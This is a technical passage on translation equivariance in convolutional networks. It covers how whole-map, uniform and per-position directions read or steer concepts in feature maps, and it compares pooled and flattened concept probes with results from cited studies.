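The wave is unchanged, and the bracket is a C × C matrix that depends only on k. Each of its C eigenvectors, multiplied by the wave, is therefore a principal component of the whole map. There are N waves with C eigenvectors each, which gives all NC components. The same holds on a two-dimensional grid, where each wave has a horizontal and a vertical frequency. The waves are complex-valued, but pairs with opposite frequencies combine into real sines and cosines, possibly with a different phase in each channel. The components with k = 0 are uniform directions.

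Bouchacourt and colleagues use these same waves to speed up their model, because shifting a wave only multiplies it by a number.

Suppose a single box is placed at a random position on an otherwise empty ring of four positions, where the channel vector is (1, 2) at the box. Whole-map PCA finds three components of equal variance, which we can take to be (1, 2) multiplied by the patterns (1, 0, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The uniform component has no variance because there is always exactly one box. No component corresponds to "box", even though the box is the only thing in the data. If we instead treat each position as a separate sample and apply PCA to the channel vectors, we get a single component, (1, 2), which explains all the variance.

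So when a whole-map decomposition of feature maps returns smooth waves, the shifts alone may have produced them. The calculation applies only to PCA, and methods that look for sparse components could recover the four located directions instead. Someone would then have to notice that the four are shifted copies of the same box.

### Edits at a shifted place

Reading a concept is only half of the matter. Let G be the layers that come after the feature map, including their non-linear steps, and suppose they are equivariant too. If we add a whole-map vector e to the map, the later activations change by

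E(x, e) = G(x + e) − G(x)

Shifting both the map and the edit by s gives G(T_s(x + e)) − G(T_s x), which equals T_s E(x, e) by equivariance, so the edit has the same effect as before, moved by s. If the network ends by averaging over positions, the effect on its output is exactly the same.

This holds only if the map moves along with the edit. Suppose the next layer applies the channel direction (1, 2) at each position of the original ring, subtracts 4, and replaces negative results with zero. The local scores of 3, 2, 12 and 0 become 0, 0, 8 and 0. Adding the vector (1, 2) at one position raises the score there by 5. The output there rises by 4 if the edit is at position 0, by 3 at position 1, by 5 at position 2 and by 1 at position 3. The same edit has different effects because the map's contents differ from position to position. If we first shift the ring by one, the contents of position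 1 move to position 2, and making the edit there raises the output by 3 again.

If the output is invariant to translation and the data is closed under shifts, equivariance guarantees that a "box" vector has the same average effect over many images at every position. Within a single image, the vector may still work in one corner but not in another.

One could instead add a single fixed vector to every map. *Artificial Neural Networks on Graded Vector Spaces* (2024) includes a theorem that covers this case, though it is stated for a layer's bias term, the constant added to the layer's output. Adding a fixed field to a feature map is translation-equivariant if and only if the field is the same at every position. Steering along a fixed whole-map direction therefore keeps the network equivariant if the direction is uniform and breaks the symmetry otherwise.

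A uniform direction that detects a concept can still fail to add it. When one box appears at a random position on an otherwise empty ring of four positions, the difference between the class means is a quarter of (1, 2) at every position. No image with a box produces that map. A real box raises the local score to 5 at one position, where the layer above outputs 1. Adding the mean difference raises the score to only 1.25 at every position, so the layer above outputs 0. Multiplying the difference by four would be equivalent to putting a box at all four positions.

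If adding a box to an image changes the feature map by a pattern D, equivariance implies that adding the box s steps away in the shifted image changes the map by T_s D. Equivariance doesn't confine D to one position, and one box will usually change several neighbouring channel vectors because they depend on overlapping patches of the image. A located direction therefore isn't automatically the right alternative. The kernel that best detects a box can also differ in width from D, so both have to be measured.

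## Which concepts are linear at one position and which only across the map

For a concept without a location, some uniform direction does at least as well as any other whole-map direction. But all whole-map directions can fail for a concept as simple as "an object is somewhere in the image", even when a channel direction detects the object perfectly at each position. Other concepts, such as "the agent is left of the goal", are linear across the map although no single position contains enough information to decide them.

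### An object that could be anywhere

Suppose a feature map has four positions and one channel, and an object produces a response of 3 at any one position. The positive examples are then (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3). The two negative examples are a blank map, (0, 0, 0, 0), and a map of faint background texture, (1, 1, 1, 1).

No whole-map direction separates the examples. Suppose weights w₁ to w₄ and a threshold t did, so that every positive scored above t and neither negative did. The blank map scores 0, so t can't be negative. The positives score 3w₁, 3w₂, 3w₃ and 3w₄, so each weight is greater than t/3, and their sum is greater than 4t/3. But that sum is the score of the texture map, which is at most t. So t would have to be greater than 4t/3, which is possible only if t is negative.

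We can also see geometrically that no linear readout separates the four positives from the blank map and the texture map. The average of the positives is 0.75 at every position, which places it three quarters of the way from the blank map to the texture map, so a linear readout would have to put this average on both sides of its threshold.

At a single position, a weight of 1 and a threshold of 2 separate the response of 3 from responses of 0 and 1. The maximum of the four local scores is 3 for every positive map, 0 for the blank map and 1 for the texture, so a channel direction followed by a maximum classifies all six maps correctly.

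The texture causes the failure. Without it, a uniform direction would work, since the positives add up to 3 and the blank map to 0. In general, if an object produces a response a at one of N positions and the texture produces b at all of them, a whole-map direction can separate the object from both negatives only if a is greater than Nb. On a 7 × 7 map, a texture response of 0.07 is enough to prevent this when the object's response is 3. Real layers have many channels, so a readout may be able to subtract the texture using another channel that responds to it, but not if the texture and the object produce channel vectors that differ only in strength.

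This problem also arises in multiple-instance learning, where each training example is a "bag" of feature vectors and only the bag has a label. Foulds and Frank use keychains as an example in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*. A keychain is useful if at least one of its keys opens a door, and the learner knows which keychains are useful but not which keys. Under this "standard assumption", the bag's label is the logical OR of its members' hidden labels. A feature map is a bag of channel vectors if we ignore their arrangement. Foulds and Frank point out that a rule in which all members contribute equally to the label can't represent the standard assumption.

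If the blank map were missing from the training data, a whole-map direction could separate the remaining examples by detecting the absence of texture rather than an object. With a weight of −1 everywhere, the positives score −3 and the texture −4, so a threshold of −3.5 works. This readout would classify a blank map as containing an object.

*Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) describes a test for this mistake. In the training data, every negative bag contained a conspicuous extra vector that no positive bag had. In the test data, the vector appeared in the positive bags instead. A network that takes the maximum of its local scores still ranked the test bags perfectly. Adding a vector to a bag can never lower the maximum, so such a network can't treat the vector's absence as evidence that a bag is positive. Four newer networks, which combine the vectors more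 freely, also ranked the training bags perfectly, but they ranked the positive test bags below the negative ones. So did a method that sums over the vectors.

### What a sum and a maximum discard

A sum depends on a concept's size and number as well as its presence. The maps (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) both add up to 3, although the first has one strong response and the second has three weak ones. A sum of 6 could come from two objects, or from one object that covers two positions. Mikriukov and colleagues describe their 1D-CAV, which they compute from channel averages, as unaffected by a concept's location or size. On an equivariant map, this is right about location but wrong about size, because an average grows with the number of positions an object covers.

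Max pooling gives 3 for both (3, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3, 3). Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expected it to make a probe insensitive to scale as well as position, though they didn't test this. Their expectation seems right if the layer marks the object's whole area with the same value. If that value changes with the object's size, the maximum will change too.

Max pooling discards information that can't easily be recovered. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) proves that fewer than M max-pooled features can't determine the sum of M numbers, whatever functions we apply before and after pooling. Each maximum comes from one of the numbers, so with fewer than M maxima, at least one number isn't needed for any of them. If the numbers are all different, replacing the unneeded one with a copy of another changes the sum but none of the maxima.

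Conversely, a sum can replace a maximum if each value first goes through a non-linear function. In the four-position example, squaring the values gives totals of 9 for the positives, 4 for the texture and 0 for the blank map, so a threshold of 6 separates the positives from the rest. With 49 positions, squaring no longer works because the texture totals 49 and the positives still total 9, but fourth powers give 81 for the positives and 49 for the texture. Foulds and Frank report a general result by Gärtner and colleagues that if some readout separates the individual members, a sum of suitable non-linear features separates the bags.

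A convolutional layer can do this more simply by subtracting 1 from each value and replacing negative results with zero. The object's response becomes 2 and the texture's becomes 0, so a uniform direction in the next layer detects the object. "Present anywhere" can therefore be non-linear across the map in one layer and linear in the next.

Mean and max pooling also make different errors. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) notes that many negative members can outweigh a few positive ones in a mean, while a single negative member with a high score can make the maximum wrongly high. The second problem gets worse as the map gets larger. If a local readout gave a false alarm at 1% of positions, and these errors were independent, 39% of maps with 49 positions would contain at least one.

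Training involves a similar trade-off. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that a maximum implements the standard assumption directly but gives all the credit to one member, which can make training unstable. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which is about detecting hallucinations in text, proves that averaging weakens the training signal when few tokens carry a feature, because the gradient scales, up to constants, with the share of tokens that carry it.

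### Two concepts together, and counting

Some concepts cannot be detected even by taking the maximum score over positions. Foulds and Frank contrast waterfalls with beaches. An image shows a waterfall if any part of it does, but a beach needs both water and sand. On a map with two positions, the positives are (water, sand) and (sand, water), and the negatives are (water, water) and (sand, sand). Each pair contains water once and sand once at each position, so the two positive maps have the same sum as the two negative maps. The two pairs therefore have the same total score under any whole-map direction, and no threshold can separate the positives from the negatives.

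The maximum of a single local readout also fails, because any patch that could trigger it also appears in a negative map. Two maxima work, one for water and one for sand. If each is 1 when its concept is present, they add up to 2 for a beach and 1 otherwise. The max-based network that passed Raff and Holt's first test failed another that required two concepts together.

*A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems* (2003) calls concepts like the beach "presence-based" and defines two more general types. Threshold-based concepts require a minimum number of members of each kind, and count-based concepts can also set a maximum.

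If each object occupies one position and produces the same response, a uniform direction gives the number of objects, up to a constant, so "at least two objects" is also linear. "Exactly two objects" is not. The sum of a map with an object at position 1 and a map with objects at 1, 2 and 3 equals the sum of a map with objects at 1 and 2 and a map with objects at 1 and 3. The first two maps are negative examples of "exactly two objects" and the other two are positive, so no whole-map direction can separate them.

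### The column of a single object

Now suppose the grid has edges and its columns are numbered from 1 at the left. As with the box on the ring, we can find the column of a single object of known strength from its score along a whole-map direction whose weights increase with the column number. A uniform direction doesn't work, because its score is the same wherever the object is. A channel direction at one position only shows whether the object is at that position.

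Dividing the score by the total response removes the need to know the strength, but the result is a ratio of two linear readouts, one with uniform weights, so it is no longer linear.

*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) put a similar operation, the spatial soft-argmax, into a network that controls a robot arm from camera images. For each channel, the layer exponentiates the responses and divides them by their total, which gives positive weights s_ij that sum to 1. It then computes the weighted average column, Σ s_ij x_ij, where x_ij is the column coordinate of position (i, j), and computes the average row the same way.

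*Numerical Coordinate Regression with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Nibali, He and colleagues, 2018) writes the last step as an inner product between the normalised map and a fixed map of coordinates. The coordinate map is a whole-map direction. In the paper's example, the columns of a 5 × 5 map have coordinates −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The normalised map has a weight of 0.6 at one position in the 0.4 column and 0.1 at each of its four neighbours. The three weights in that column contribute 0.32, the right neighbour contributes 0.08 and the left neighbour contributes 0, so the inner product is 0.4.

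They also explain why it helps to fix these weights instead of learning them. If all the training objects are in the left half of the image, a fully connected layer never properly learns its weights for the right half, and the model fails there even though its convolutions apply the same filters to both halves. A trained whole-map probe has the same weakness.

If there are two objects, the average gives a column halfway between them, where there may be nothing, and stray responses pull the average towards themselves. Nibali and colleagues reply that a network trained with this layer learns not to produce stray responses. That is fair for their purpose, but someone probing an already trained network can't rely on it. A blank map also gives a coordinate, the centre, so position and presence need separate readouts. *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning* (2015), which used soft-argmax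 coordinates to summarise camera images for a robot, also used feature presence to smooth the coordinates' paths over time.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, compared these readouts in robot policies, networks that choose a robot's movements. The last feature map of their image encoder had 3 × 3 positions and 512 channels. Over three short tasks and three types of policy, the average success rate was 90.0% when the rest of the policy received 64 soft-argmax coordinates, 81.1% with the 512 channel averages, 71.9% with the 512 channel maxima, and 70.7% with all 4,608 values of the flattened map. The flattened map contains the most information but gave the lowest success rate, perhaps because the policy had to learn from its examples how to use every position.

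On a task that required hanging up a tool precisely, the flattened map instead did better, succeeding in 8.7% of attempts compared with 4.7% for the coordinates. Chen and colleagues suspected that a 3 × 3 map was too coarse. When they computed coordinates from several layers, including earlier layers with finer maps, the success rate rose to 11.3%. The choice of readout also affected what the encoder learned, so we can't tell from these results which concepts were linear in any one network. Still, coordinates seem to be a useful summary when the task depends on where things are and the map is fine enough.

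### The agent is left of the goal

A weighted sum over the whole map can represent the relative position of two objects. For example, the agent and the goal can each have a channel that responds with 1 at the object's position and 0 elsewhere. In column c, the weight is −c for the agent's channel and +c for the goal's. The score is then the goal's column number minus the agent's, which is positive exactly when the agent is left of the goal. With the agent in column 2 and the goal in column 4, the score is 2, and if they trade places, it is −2.

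A uniform direction gives the same value on both maps because their channel sums are equal. A single position isn't enough either, because when the agent is in column 2, the channel vector at its position is the same whether the goal is in column 1 or column 4.

"Directly left of", meaning in the adjacent column of the same row, isn't linear across the map. Consider two maps, each with a single row of four columns. One has the agent in column 1 and the goal in column 2, and the other has the agent in column 3 and the goal in column 4. The relation holds in both. If the maps exchange goals, it holds in neither, but the sum of the two maps stays the same. So no whole-map direction can separate the maps where the relation holds from those where it doesn't. A neighbourhood readout two positions wide can, by adding the agent's response on the left to the goal's response on the right. Its maximum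 over the map is 2 if the agent is directly left of the goal, and at most 1 otherwise.

### Why averaging over shifts does not apply

The relation "left of" stays the same if we move the agent and the goal together, yet only a non-uniform direction detects it. This seems to contradict the averaging result.

The averaging result assumed that every shift, including those that wrap round, leaves the label unchanged. This fails for whether the agent is left of the goal. If the agent is in column 2 and the goal in column 4 on a ring of four columns, shifting both right by one moves the agent to column 3 and the goal to column 1, so the agent is now on the right. The concept is undefined on a ring, because each object is both left and right of the other, depending on which way we go round. It is well defined on a grid with edges, but only shifts that keep both objects in view preserve it, so the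 average over all shifts would include maps with the wrong label.

For shifts that keep everything in view, we can calculate how the score changes. Let A_c and G_c be the agent's and the goal's total responses in column c. The score is Σ_c c(G_c − A_c), and shifting the map s columns to the right adds

s × (Σ_c G_c − Σ_c A_c)

This is zero if the agent and the goal each appear exactly once with equal strength, but not if there are two goals and one agent. If a six-column grid has goals in columns 1 and 2 and the agent in column 4, the score is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, which correctly places the agent on the right. If everything moves two columns to the right, the score becomes 3 + 4 − 6 = 1, although the agent is still to the right of both goals.

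The direction is therefore invariant on the maps of a game with one agent and one goal but, unlike a uniform direction, not on every tensor.

### Fixed places and concepts copied to every position

The concept "an object in the top right corner" is linear in both senses. A channel direction at that corner detects it, and so does the corresponding located direction in the flattened map. A uniform direction can't detect it, because it gives an object the same score wherever the object is.

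Some concepts tend to occur in one place but aren't defined by it. Sky, for example, is still sky at the bottom of a tilted photograph. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that vectors with one weight per position and none for individual channels could suit "sky" or "ground", but a vector that ignores channels can't distinguish sky from a wall. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes for "building" often relied on something in the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign that the photograph showed an outdoor scene. If so, the probes used a fixed place as a shortcut for a concept that can appear elsewhere.

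A deep layer can also encode a relation across the whole map at every position. Its channel vectors may depend on the entire image, so the layer could compute whether the agent is left of the goal and write the answer into one channel everywhere. The answer could then be read with a channel direction at any position or with a uniform direction. Some game-playing networks similarly spread the next action over all squares. A probe can therefore succeed at one square even if the concept isn't about that square.

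On a grid that wraps around, an exactly shift-equivariant network can't write an object's column into every position. Shifting the image changes the object's column, but it only shifts the network's channels, and a channel with the same value everywhere stays the same when shifted. A real network would have to use the edges of the image or some other break in the symmetry.

A layer could instead write information that is relative to each position. In a single row of four columns with the goal in column 4, a channel for "the goal is to the right of here" would be (1, 1, 1, 0). An agent in column 2 gives (0, 1, 0, 0) in its own channel. Adding the two channels gives (1, 2, 1, 0), and the 2 at the agent's position shows that the agent is left of the goal. With the agent in column 4 and the goal in column 2, the sum is (1, 0, 0, 1), which contains no 2. The concept can now be read by applying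 the same channel direction at every position and taking the maximum, because an earlier layer has already made the comparison across the map.

The table lists which readouts can express each concept in a single layer. Unless otherwise noted, each object occupies one position and produces a fixed response, and the background is blank. The readout in the last column applies one channel direction at every position and takes the maximum, except where noted.

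| Concept | Channel direction at one fixed position | Uniform direction | Any whole-map direction | Maximum of local scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the top right corner | Yes, at that corner | No | Yes | No |
| Object anywhere, blank background | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Object anywhere, faint texture in the same channel | No | No | No | Yes |
| Water and sand both present | No | No | No | Only with a separate maximum for each |
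| Number of objects | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exactly two objects | No | No | No | No |
| Column of a single object | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agent left of goal, one of each | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agent directly left of goal | No | No | No | Yes, with a readout two positions wide |
| Relation already copied to every position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

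## How far real convolutional networks are translation-equivariant

The arguments for shared kernels and uniform directions apply better to a real network the more closely its feature maps shift with the image. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) froze the convolutional layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier, and trained several output heads to recognise 160 kinds of object. An output head is the part of a network that turns the last feature map into an answer. One head flattened the last map, which had 8 × 8 positions and 512 channels, giving each class its own whole-map direction. Another first averaged each channel over the positions, giving each class a uniform direction with a sixty-fourth as many weights.

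They shifted the test images by up to 50 pixels in each direction, and pixels that moved off one side reappeared on the opposite side. Averaged over all the shifts, accuracy was lower than for unshifted images by 9 percentage points with the flattened head and 6 with the pooled head. If the feature map had shifted exactly with the image, the pooled head's scores wouldn't have changed. The 6-point drop therefore comes from the convolutional part of the network, where downsampling and the image's borders both disturb equivariance.

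### Shifts that fall between grid positions

Most networks shrink the map through their layers. A layer with a stride of 2 computes an output at every second position, which halves each side of the map. If its input moves by two positions, its output can move by one, but if the input moves by only one, the output would have to move by half a position, which isn't possible.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) to show how downsampling can break translation equivariance. Taking the maximum of each successive pair gives (0, 1, 0, 1), but after a shift of one step it gives (1, 1, 1, 1). A uniform direction with a weight of 1 at every position would score 2 before the shift and 4 after it. Zhang's remedy is to take the maximum at every step, blur the result, and then drop every second value. This gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) before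 the shift and 0.75 everywhere after it, so the uniform direction scores 3 both times.

Zhang also compared shifted feature maps inside a VGG network whose edges wrapped round to remove border effects. Equivariance was exact up to the first downsampling step. After that it was exact only for shifts by an even number of pixels, and each further step doubled the required multiple. ResNet-50 reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 map, a factor of 32 in each dimension. Even without border effects, its last map would therefore be guaranteed to shift exactly with the image only when the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 32 pixels, which is true of one shift in 1,024.

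The averaging argument for uniform directions needs only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, because these move the 7 × 7 map by whole positions. Downsampling alone therefore gives no reason to weight positions differently. It does make the channel vector for a box depend on where the box falls within a 32-pixel cell. A shared channel direction has to work for all these variants, so it is sensible to train a probe on objects at many offsets.

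The effect on a network's answers can be large. The best recent figures are for a small vision transformer, which isn't a convolutional network but also downsamples. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a random wrap-round shift changed its prediction for 16.3% of images, and the worst shift for each image lowered its accuracy from 70.4% to 50.9%. With a version redesigned to avoid the problem, a random shift changed the prediction for only 0.8% of images. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) made convolutional networks perfectly invariant to wrap-round shifts by adaptively choosing which positions to keep when downsampling.

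Blurring helps less. It made ResNet-50's predictions for two shifted copies of an image agree up to 2.1 percentage points more often and raised its accuracy slightly. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that even with blurring, a one-pixel shift could have up to a 20% chance of changing the top prediction for images unlike those in the training set.

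### What happens at the border

A 3 × 3 kernel centred on a corner pixel extends beyond the image. The usual solution is zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros to keep the output grid the same size, but these zeros stay in place when the image moves.

Suppose a row has four columns and each layer's kernel copies the value of each position's right-hand neighbour, which moves everything one column to the left. An object in column 1 leaves the map. After three layers, only an object that started in column 4 remains, so the maximum over the row is 1 if the object started there and 0 otherwise, even though every layer uses the same kernel at every position and the readout ignores position.

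Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks learn to do this. One layer with a single 5 × 5 kernel, followed by a maximum over all positions, perfectly classified whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right of an image. They then placed small photographs on a black background and widened the black margins to test how far from the border this is possible. BagNet-33, whose outputs each depend on a patch only 33 pixels wide, failed far from the border, but ResNet-18 still succeeded at 128 pixels. No pixel in a standard 224 × 224 image is more than 112 pixels from the border, so in a deep network the border can affect every position.

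In another of their experiments, the class depended on whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, the first class always appeared near the top of the image and the second near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it. The networks had four layers and took the maximum over positions at the end.

| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed |
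|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-round padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the usual padding, the network mostly learned to tell top from bottom instead of whether red was left of green. The wider padding applies every kernel weight to every pixel, including those at the edges, so the network had to learn the intended relation.

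The network without any padding relied on location the most, yet Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that a lack of padding prevents networks from encoding position. The two findings are compatible if we distinguish single positions from the whole map. Without padding, every output position applies the same function to its own patch of the image, so a channel vector depends on its absolute position only through what the patch contains. But pixels near the edge belong to fewer patches. With a kernel three pixels wide, the first pixel in a row contributes to one output, the second to two, and those in the middle to three. A sum or maximum over the map can therefore change when an object moves towards the edge. In such a network it is right to use the same channel direction at every position, but a uniform direction isn't exactly invariant. Zero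 padding disturbs both the consistency of channel directions across positions and the invariance of uniform directions.

Borders and downsampling seem to reduce equivariance separately. Kayhan and van Gemert measured how often a ResNet-50 trained on part of ImageNet made the same prediction for two diagonal shifts of an image. The rate was 90.2% for the standard network, 91.4% with wider padding, 91.7% with Zhang's blurring and 92.8% with both. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) reports a small test of a network with two zero-padded layers, a pooled head and no downsampling. Its predictions stayed the same after one-pixel shifts 85% of the time. Some of the changes may have occurred because each shift pushed a row or column of pixels out of the image.

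### Position inside the channel vectors

Shifting an all-black image changes nothing, so an exactly equivariant network would produce the same channel vector at every position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found that real classifiers are far from equivariant. They froze two networks trained on ImageNet, collected feature maps from five depths, and resized them to a common 28 × 28 grid. They then trained a single 3 × 3 convolution to output the same map for every image, with values rising steadily from left to right.

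On black images, the rank correlation between the output and the target was 0.987 for ResNet-152 and 0.751 for VGG16. On photographs, it was 0.933 and 0.742. The same readout applied to the pixels of the photographs gave a correlation of 0.012, so the position information came from the networks.

They also varied the width of the readout. For VGG16 on photographs, the correlation was 0.542 with a 1 × 1 kernel, 0.742 with 3 × 3 and 0.828 with 7 × 7. A 1 × 1 kernel is a channel direction, so a single channel vector contains a fair amount of information about its column, and neighbouring vectors add more. The correlation also rose from 0.101 at the shallowest of the five depths to 0.657 at the deepest, which fits the idea that the border's influence spreads inwards layer by layer.

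When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.742 to 0.381. This is good but not conclusive evidence that padding is the main source of the position information, because the network was trained with padding and its activations may have deteriorated without it. The remaining correlation could come from the photographs. If the subject is usually in the middle, a patch with the subject on its right is probably in the left half of the picture.

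In the simplest case, the border adds a fixed vector b_p to the channel vector at position p, which raises the score of a shared channel direction v there by v · b_p. If the border adds (1, 0) at the left edge, the direction (1, 2) scores 1 too high there. One could correct this with a different threshold at each position, or with a direction at right angles to the border's contribution, just as the wheel detector was unaffected by light. With 2,048 channels, a direction can avoid a few dimensions and lose little.

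Islam and colleagues found that their position readout made its largest errors on things like faces, people and cats, so activations in real networks aren't simply the sum of a position part and a content part. This gives some reason to let the 49 channel directions in a whole-map direction differ, if there are enough examples to learn the differences.

Channel averages can still contain information about position. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, put a small picture in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell from the network's channel averages alone. It was right every time on grids of up to 7 × 7 cells, with three kinds of padding. They also recovered location from a frozen ResNet-18 trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. So a uniform direction can detect "an object in the top right corner", provided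 that earlier layers have used the border to give objects there a different channel vector.

Islam and colleagues concluded that position depends on the order of the channels, but object identity mostly does not. Randomly shuffling the averages before the final layer reduced location accuracy on the 7 × 7 grid to about 21–24%, but reduced object recognition only from about 82% to 70% with zero padding. The comparison is not quite fair, because the location task has 49 possible answers and the object task has ten. On a 3 × 3 grid, which has nine possible locations, the shuffled network's accuracy was 78.8% for location and 73.6% for objects.

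They have better evidence that networks use this information. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, they ranked 2,048 channels by how much each channel's average changed when they mirrored the image. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the network's score (the average overlap between predicted and true regions) from 74.0% to 64.7%, while setting 500 random channels to zero lowered it only to 70.5%. Mirroring also reverses the shapes of objects, but rankings that corrected for this by mirroring the kernels gave a similar result.

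### Pooled and flattened output heads

The head can make a network depend on position or reduce that dependence, whatever the convolutions do. Early classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG flattened the last feature map into dense layers, which can weight each position differently. ResNet and most later designs average the map over all positions, which reduces the dependence.

A flattened head treats all positions alike only if it learns to do so from its training data. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained networks to recognise small items at one place on a large black canvas and tested them on the same items everywhere else. On handwritten letters, a VGG16 with random initial weights scored about 5%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing. One pretrained to classify ImageNet scored 84%. Biscione and Bowers suspected that the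 random cropping used in ImageNet training was responsible, because it shows the network the same objects in many places. Training on much simpler images placed all over the canvas often had a similar effect.

When each letter appeared in only one ninth of the canvas during training, the network recognised it only there, even though the letters together covered the whole canvas. This agrees with the averaging argument, which needs every shifted copy of each example. Learned invariance also weakened when networks were trained further on the same rendered 3D objects in one place. Their accuracy across the whole canvas fell from at least 95% to 80%.

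With a pooled head, VGG16 reached 98% on this kind of test without pretraining. ResNet-50 also pools, but it did badly when trained from random weights, and its accuracy formed a checkerboard across the canvas. Biscione and Bowers couldn't explain the difference. The checkerboard suggests that downsampling is the cause, since the network had seen each item at only one offset within a cell, but VGG16 downsamples just as much.

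Giving a head channel averages doesn't make it translation-invariant if it can also use the separate positions. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested a head that received both the flattened map and channel averages from five depths, and it lost 9 points under shifts, as much as a head that received only the flattened map. Layers before the head can also have position-specific weights. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared five normalisation layers and found a large error under whole-pixel shifts in only one, which normalises over channels, height and width together. The error probably arises because this layer usually learns a separate scale for every channel at every position.

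Reinforcement-learning policies, which choose actions in a game or for a robot, commonly flatten the last map into a dense layer. This suits the task, because whether to go left or right depends on where things are. However, the same channel vector can then have different effects at different positions. Suppose a flattened head on the ring of four positions has the weights (1, 2), (1, 2), (0, 0) and (−1, −2). Adding the box vector (1, 2) at position 0 or 1 raises the output by 5, adding it at position 2 has no effect, and adding it at position 3 lowers the output by 5. With a pooled head that applies (1, 2) to the channel averages, adding the vector at any position would raise the output by 1.25.

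The convolutions in this example can be perfectly equivariant, producing the same vector for a box at all four positions. So even if steering a maze-solving agent works better in one part of the maze than in another, the agent may still represent the concept the same way in both. Testing this requires reading the concept at each position before the dense layer.

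## Labelled concept classifiers in image networks: pooled against flattened activations

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared whole-map directions with uniform directions on photographs by training the same classifier twice for each of their 148 concepts, once on the flattened feature map and once on each channel's total over the map. Every concept was a type of object, such as a building, dog or car, and had 100 training images. They took the 7 × 7 × 2048 activations from the first block of ResNet-50's last stage, and tested each classifier on 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

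### The same classifier with and without a weight for each position

A flattened classifier has a weight v_(c,h,w) for channel c at row h and column w. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues made it uniform with the constraint

v_(c,h,w) = α_c

which gives each channel the same weight at every position. In practice, this means training the classifier on the 2,048 channel totals.

They measured ordinary accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and then made the test harder by replacing the background of each test image with a random image that didn't contain the concept. A horse classifier that relies on pasture should fail this test. They also measured how much of the evidence for a concept came from inside the object's outline. To do this, they split each score into local scores, one per position, and subtracted an equal share of the classifier's threshold from each. On the 2 × 2 map from earlier, the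 weights (1, 2) give local scores of 3, 2, 12 and 0. A threshold of 4 takes 1 from each, leaving 2, 1, 11 and −1. If the object is at the bottom left, it accounts for 11 of the 14 units of positive evidence, a share of 0.79.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues repeated the comparison for several ways of finding a vector. Besides the usual classifier, they tried the difference between the two class means, which Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call a Pattern-CAV. They trained the segmentation vector so that its local scores are high inside the object's outline and low elsewhere. The mixed vector is the average of the classifier and segmentation vectors, and the joint vector is trained on both tasks at once. In each cell of the table, the first number is for flattened activations and the second for pooled ones.

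| Vector | Accuracy | Accuracy with swapped backgrounds | Share of evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 → 0.848 | 0.551 → 0.571 | 0.161 → 0.186 |
| Mean difference (Pattern-CAV) | 0.804 → 0.823 | 0.535 → 0.539 | 0.143 → 0.155 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 → 0.728 | 0.590 → 0.607 | 0.231 → 0.225 |
| Mixed | 0.831 → 0.848 | 0.571 → 0.586 | 0.193 → 0.205 |
| Joint | 0.815 → 0.821 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.147 → 0.152 |

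Pooling improved 14 of the 15 figures, although some gains are no larger than the standard deviations over five repeats, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.014. The mean-difference vectors give the cleanest comparison, because averaging a flattened vector over the positions yields exactly the pooled one, and no training step could favour either version. Accuracy still rose by 1.9 percentage points, as it did for the classifiers, so the part of the flattened vectors that varied with position reduced accuracy on new images.

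These gains are small compared with the effect of the background. Changing the background lowered the flattened classifiers' accuracy from 82.9% to 55.1%, and pooling recovered only 2 of the 28 points lost. Part of the drop may be an artefact of the test, because a channel vector this deep in ResNet-50 depends on a large patch of the image, so a new background also changes the channel vectors on the object.

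The shares of evidence are hard to judge because Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues don't report how much of the image the objects covered on average. If the objects covered 15% of the image, a vector that spread its evidence evenly across the image would score 0.15, about the same as most of the flattened vectors.

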